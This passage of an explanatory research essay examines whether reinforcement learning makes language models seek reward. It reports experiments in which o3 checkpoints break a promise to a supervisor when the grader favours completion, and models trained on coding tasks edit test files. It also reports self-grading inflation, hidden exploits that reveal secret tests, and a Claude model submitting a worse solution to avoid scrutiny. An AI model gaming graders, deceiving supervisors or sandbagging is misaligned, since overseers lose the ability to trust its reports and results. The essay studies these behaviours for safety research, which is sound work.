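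The model very rarely changed its reward function, even though the function was clearly broken. Turner counts 8 cases in 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. Other accounts of the experiment give a higher count, but even ten times as many cases would be only about one trial in 400.

Turner says this is exactly what his 2022 essay predicted. The result suggests that the model had no strong, general desire for the reward number. But a model could leave its reward function alone because it never thinks of editing it. Models that can retry a task and reflect on their mistakes sometimes find exploits that they almost never find on a first attempt. Turner accepts that tampering is only one way to optimize reward. A model might choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and he didn't think anyone knew how to test reliably whether a model does this.

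Smaller models have influenced their reward more readily when doing so was easy. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B graded their own work on three tasks. When these grades determined their reward, the models inflated them without a matching gain in accuracy, especially when summarizing text. The inflation shrank when the grades no longer affected reward, though the models remained somewhat overconfident. This doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because training makes high grades more likely if they bring reward, whether or not the model recognizes the link.

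### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a way to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a matter of style that doesn't affect whether a program works. For example, Python code can build a list with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension.
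2. Describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
3. Have a language model write about 9,200 documents set in each world. Half concern the grader and half concern users.
4. Train one copy of the model on each set of documents, by next-token prediction as in pretraining.
5. Give both copies the same programming problems, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

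The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, because a copy that had read about those responses might simply imitate them.

Including a rival party keeps a copy from following the grader as a way to please users. In early trials without a rival, models trained to please different parties changed their style by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described. The researchers also used OpenAI's leadership and EU law as rivals. They included EU law as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while programming.

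To compare the two copies, they calculate a gap in log-odds:

gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

R₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions when it believes the grader prefers them, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses them when it believes the grader prefers loops. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap in log-odds is about 2.2. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the rival's.

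The logarithms are useful because a model that already uses comprehensions 90% of the time has little room to use them more. In log-odds, a rise from 90% to 98% counts for about 1.7, while a rise from 50% to 58% counts for about 0.3. The researchers add one imaginary answer of each kind to every count so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't make the gap infinite.

### Models with planted loyalties

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose aims they already knew. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the constitution experiments. One aimed to please graders, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told gpt-oss-120b whom to please and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had it rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that group as its own aim, and trained it on the results.

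When asked directly whom they optimized for, the models named the intended party in 99% of answers when that party was the grader, 94% when it was the leadership and 82% when it was users.

On short Python problems, the method identified all three loyalties. For example, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed how often the model loyal to graders used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The models loyal to graders and to the leadership also gave the expected results on three other kinds of programming task, but the model loyal to users did not. Its average gap on those tasks slightly favoured the grader over users.

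The researchers blame this model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and it had learned to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests, which worked against the new loyalty. The model loyal to users sided with them more than the original did on all four kinds of task. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have offered it for a model whose loyalty was unknown. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing related models than for determining whom a single model serves.

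### Four stages of o3's training

The main experiment makes such a comparison. OpenAI saved checkpoints (copies of the model) at different points while using reinforcement learning to make its o3 model more capable. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, none of which had had safety training. They trained 36 copies of each, to cover every pair of parties, three choices of style and both directions. They gave the copies 14 kinds of programming task. Ten of these involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers measured only the style of the code.

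On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more inclined to follow any preference they had read about.

The growth was uneven, however. This table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest:

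| Task | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the ten tasks with a moral conflict, 20 of the 30 comparisons gave a probability above 0.95. The researchers don't know why the effect was weaker on the ethical dilemmas and the longer exercises. These tasks may make models think less about graders, or the copies may have recalled the documents less often while working.

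These probabilities account for random variation in the answers but not in the training. The researchers trained one copy for each condition. To estimate how much results vary between training runs, they trained a smaller model five times in the same setting, and the five rates stayed within about six points of one another. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so completely new documents might have produced more variation.

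### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing a task, because using the wrong kind of quotation mark harms nobody. The model needs a certain tool to edit a file, but to get permission for its work it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. After training on the documents, the copies broke their promise at these rates:

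| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often in the second case, by 78 points, whereas a model loyal to its developers would have broken it more often. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the model writes that the leadership condemns broken commitments, then that the grader runs tests, which will fail if the model stops. So it makes the promise and breaks it.

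The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any of the documents. It became much more honest after reading that the grader rewards honesty. By default it acted as if its grader rewarded completion, which is a sensible guess about a grader that runs tests. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length.

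A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The model's beliefs about the grader strongly affected its behaviour at the late checkpoint but only slightly at the early one.

### Models trained to exploit tests

A model that learns to cheat on tests might pick up only a few tricks, or it might learn to care about graders in general. To find out which, Højmark and colleagues used two models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

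On short Python problems, the researchers again measured how much the use of comprehensions changed with the grader's preference, averaged over the three rivals:

| Model | Before training to exploit tests | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, and editing a test file is unrelated to how a program builds a list. If the models had learned only these exploits, their style should not have become so sensitive to the grader's preferences. At least in gpt-oss-120b, reward for exploiting tests seems to have strengthened something more general, such as a tendency to consider the grader's preferences.

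The evidence from Kimi K2.5 is weaker. Its change was small, and on the task with the promise its gaps were uncertain or negative, mainly because it almost never used one of the two styles of error handling. Redwood had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b responded to this training faster and wrote more openly about seeking reward. The measurements are consistent with that impression, but two models provide little evidence about how common the effect is.

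### Other explanations for o3's trend

The late o3 checkpoint wrote about the invented facts more often than the early one, so it might have followed the grader more because it remembered the documents more often. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a party's preference, the average gap still grew. But this check provides limited evidence, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added tasks, and none on several.

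When the checkpoints did mention the documents, they wrote almost entirely about the grader rather than its rivals. This could be a sign of reward-seeking, or it could mean that a grader's wishes seem more relevant to code than a lawmaker's or an executive's. The researchers suggest that setting the grader against Python's official style guide could help separate these explanations, but they haven't run this experiment.

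They also checked whether longer reasoning, nonsensical answers or the use of log-odds could explain the trend, and concluded that none of these could. The late checkpoint found the documents slightly less believable than the early one did, but the difference was similar for every party.

A version of the experiment that takes less compute gives a different result. The researchers stated the preferences of the grader and its rival in the prompt instead of training the model on documents. Both checkpoints tended to side with the grader, but the late one did not consistently do so more than the early one. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the instructions that come before the user's message,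 the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other tests also showed no consistent order between the checkpoints.

The researchers think that the late checkpoint more often recognizes such prompts as tests and reasons about what the tester wants. It is also worse at following instructions in general. Small changes to these prompts can change the results. When the preferences were in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later model, sided with the grader by 19 and 40 points against the two rivals. After the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden bug, it sided slightly against the grader.

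Such fragility is a good reason to distrust the prompts. But the researchers also prefer the documents because their results match the expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. The experiment was supposed to test that expectation, so agreement with it shouldn't count for much.

The study has other limits. It covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and we don't know how safety training would have changed the results. Something the researchers didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have influenced the checkpoints more than the grader did. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers found only one answer, out of about 80,000 from all the models they tested, in which a model questioned whether the invented information was true, but they could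 look only for written doubts.

### Awareness that models don't write down

Developers can look for thoughts about graders in a model's activations as well as in its text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports that tests before release found significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. This awareness increases during training and is lower in ordinary use.

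Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, including episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For the newer model, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports hidden awareness in about 24% of training episodes in programming environments where gaming the grader was a high risk, and active exploitation in 6%. The 24% figure is second-hand, and it covers only environments where gaming was unusually tempting, so it doesn't show how often the model thinks about graders elsewhere.

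Anthropic tested whether this awareness affects behaviour by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. Steering against the representation of the grader changed how the model communicated in programming environments. Højmark and colleagues report that this steering also lowered the model's reward in training. The representation therefore seems to have helped the model earn reward, as a positive skill gap in the toy model of training on many tasks would imply. But steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to graders.

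Another reason for caution comes from *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 research update. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt in each pair told the model that a script would verify its answer, and the other that a human would evaluate it. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts, then added the average to the model's activations as it worked on other tasks.

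Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to let a person die in one fictional scenario and to leak secrets in another. The model also gave more answers that it knew to be false, sometimes reasoning that a trivia test might count a common misconception as correct. Steering towards the human evaluator made the model more willing to give a better answer that would score lower under the stated grading rule.

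The trivia answers look like reward-seeking, but the violence doesn't, since it is hard to see why an automated grader would reward it. The researchers suggest that thoughts of automated grading bring out a different character in the model, perhaps one that treats the situation as a game to win. Some of their results don't have a simple explanation. For instance, steering towards the human made the model game the tests more on a set of impossible programming tasks.

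The prompts also differed in both who graded the answer and what they graded, since a script usually checks whether an answer is correct while a person judges its overall quality. One reader tested the first difference alone and found that steering towards a machine grader, without the emphasis on correctness, still widened the gap between how well answers met the grading rule and how good they were. The gap was 8 with strong steering towards the human and 30 with strong steering towards the machine. The corresponding gaps for a random pattern were 17 and 14.

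If a model changes character whenever it thinks about graders, its behaviour can depend on a grader even if it is not seeking reward. This is less of a problem for the experiments with documents, because both copies of a model read the same amount about graders and only the grader's preference differs. A general change of character should therefore affect both copies in the same way.

### Turner's two predictions

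Turner's first prediction is that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. The prediction fails if a credible published result shows a trained system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time and learned to do so from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

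The o3 checkpoints come closest to meeting the condition about standard training. Their behaviour developed during a real training run, and the documents described what graders prefer but contained no instruction to obey.

These experiments have not met the condition about choosing reward over the task. Two of them don't make the model choose between the two, because a checkpoint that breaks its promise still completes the programming task, and a program with the quotation marks the grader rewards still works. Asking for an odd number when the grader rewards even ones does force that choice, but it is a single simple task. Across the tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, well short of 70%, and many of those tests did not require giving up the task.

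The condition about influencing the signal is the furthest from being met. The o3 checkpoints looked for grading scripts and similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts on some tests, but reading a script doesn't change the reward it computes. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, which is also a way to get information. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

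Redwood's two models are a harder case because they learned to edit the tests that decided whether a solution earned reward. This is much closer to tampering with a reward function than hardcoding an answer is. Whether it counts as pursuing reward depends on whether we treat the tests as part of the task or part of the reward. Even if it counts, nobody has shown that these models would reliably abandon a task they could do in order to get the reward without doing it. After training on the documents, the Kimi model edited the test file in only 13% of attempts on a task with an impossible test, and the gpt-oss model in 2%.

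The two small models that inflated their own grades influenced their reward, but the experiment didn't offer them a choice between reward and the task. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the model could change its reward function but almost never did.

Turner's second prediction, about the cause, fails only if the first one does and researchers also show that the system isn't just acting out what it has read about AI. They could do this by finding the behaviour in a model that had read nothing about AI, by showing that it persists after they reliably remove the stereotype of the misbehaving machine, or by showing through credible analysis that reinforcement learning dynamics alone produced it.

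The o3 results are relevant to the last of these. All four checkpoints come from the same training run, so their pretraining data can't by itself explain why the later ones followed the grader more. Reinforcement learning must have contributed, but it might have done so by strengthening a character the model had learned from that data. Højmark and colleagues did not test for this.

Both predictions therefore still stand, but a critic could fairly say the first is too hard to refute. In a well-built training system, a model can't access the number the learning process uses, so even a model that wanted reward above everything else would have to satisfy its grader like any other model, and would never meet the condition about influencing the signal. The late o3 checkpoint deceived a supervisor when it thought the grader would approve. It left its reward function alone, but that makes little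 difference to someone relying on the supervisor.

Turner has a reason to be strict. His 2022 claim was about pursuing reward for its own sake, and a looser test would count specification gaming as evidence against it. But his wording leaves some room for dispute. Hardcoding the answers to a test could be called deceiving the process that assigns reward, although he clearly means to exclude it. A Claude model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to deceive whoever reviewed the score, and its worse solution would have lowered that score.

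A more direct test would combine the strengths of the two main experiments. Researchers could give successive checkpoints from one training run tasks they can do and a score they can change only by abandoning the task. If later checkpoints chose to change the score more often, the trend would count against Turner's claim long before any of them reached 70%.
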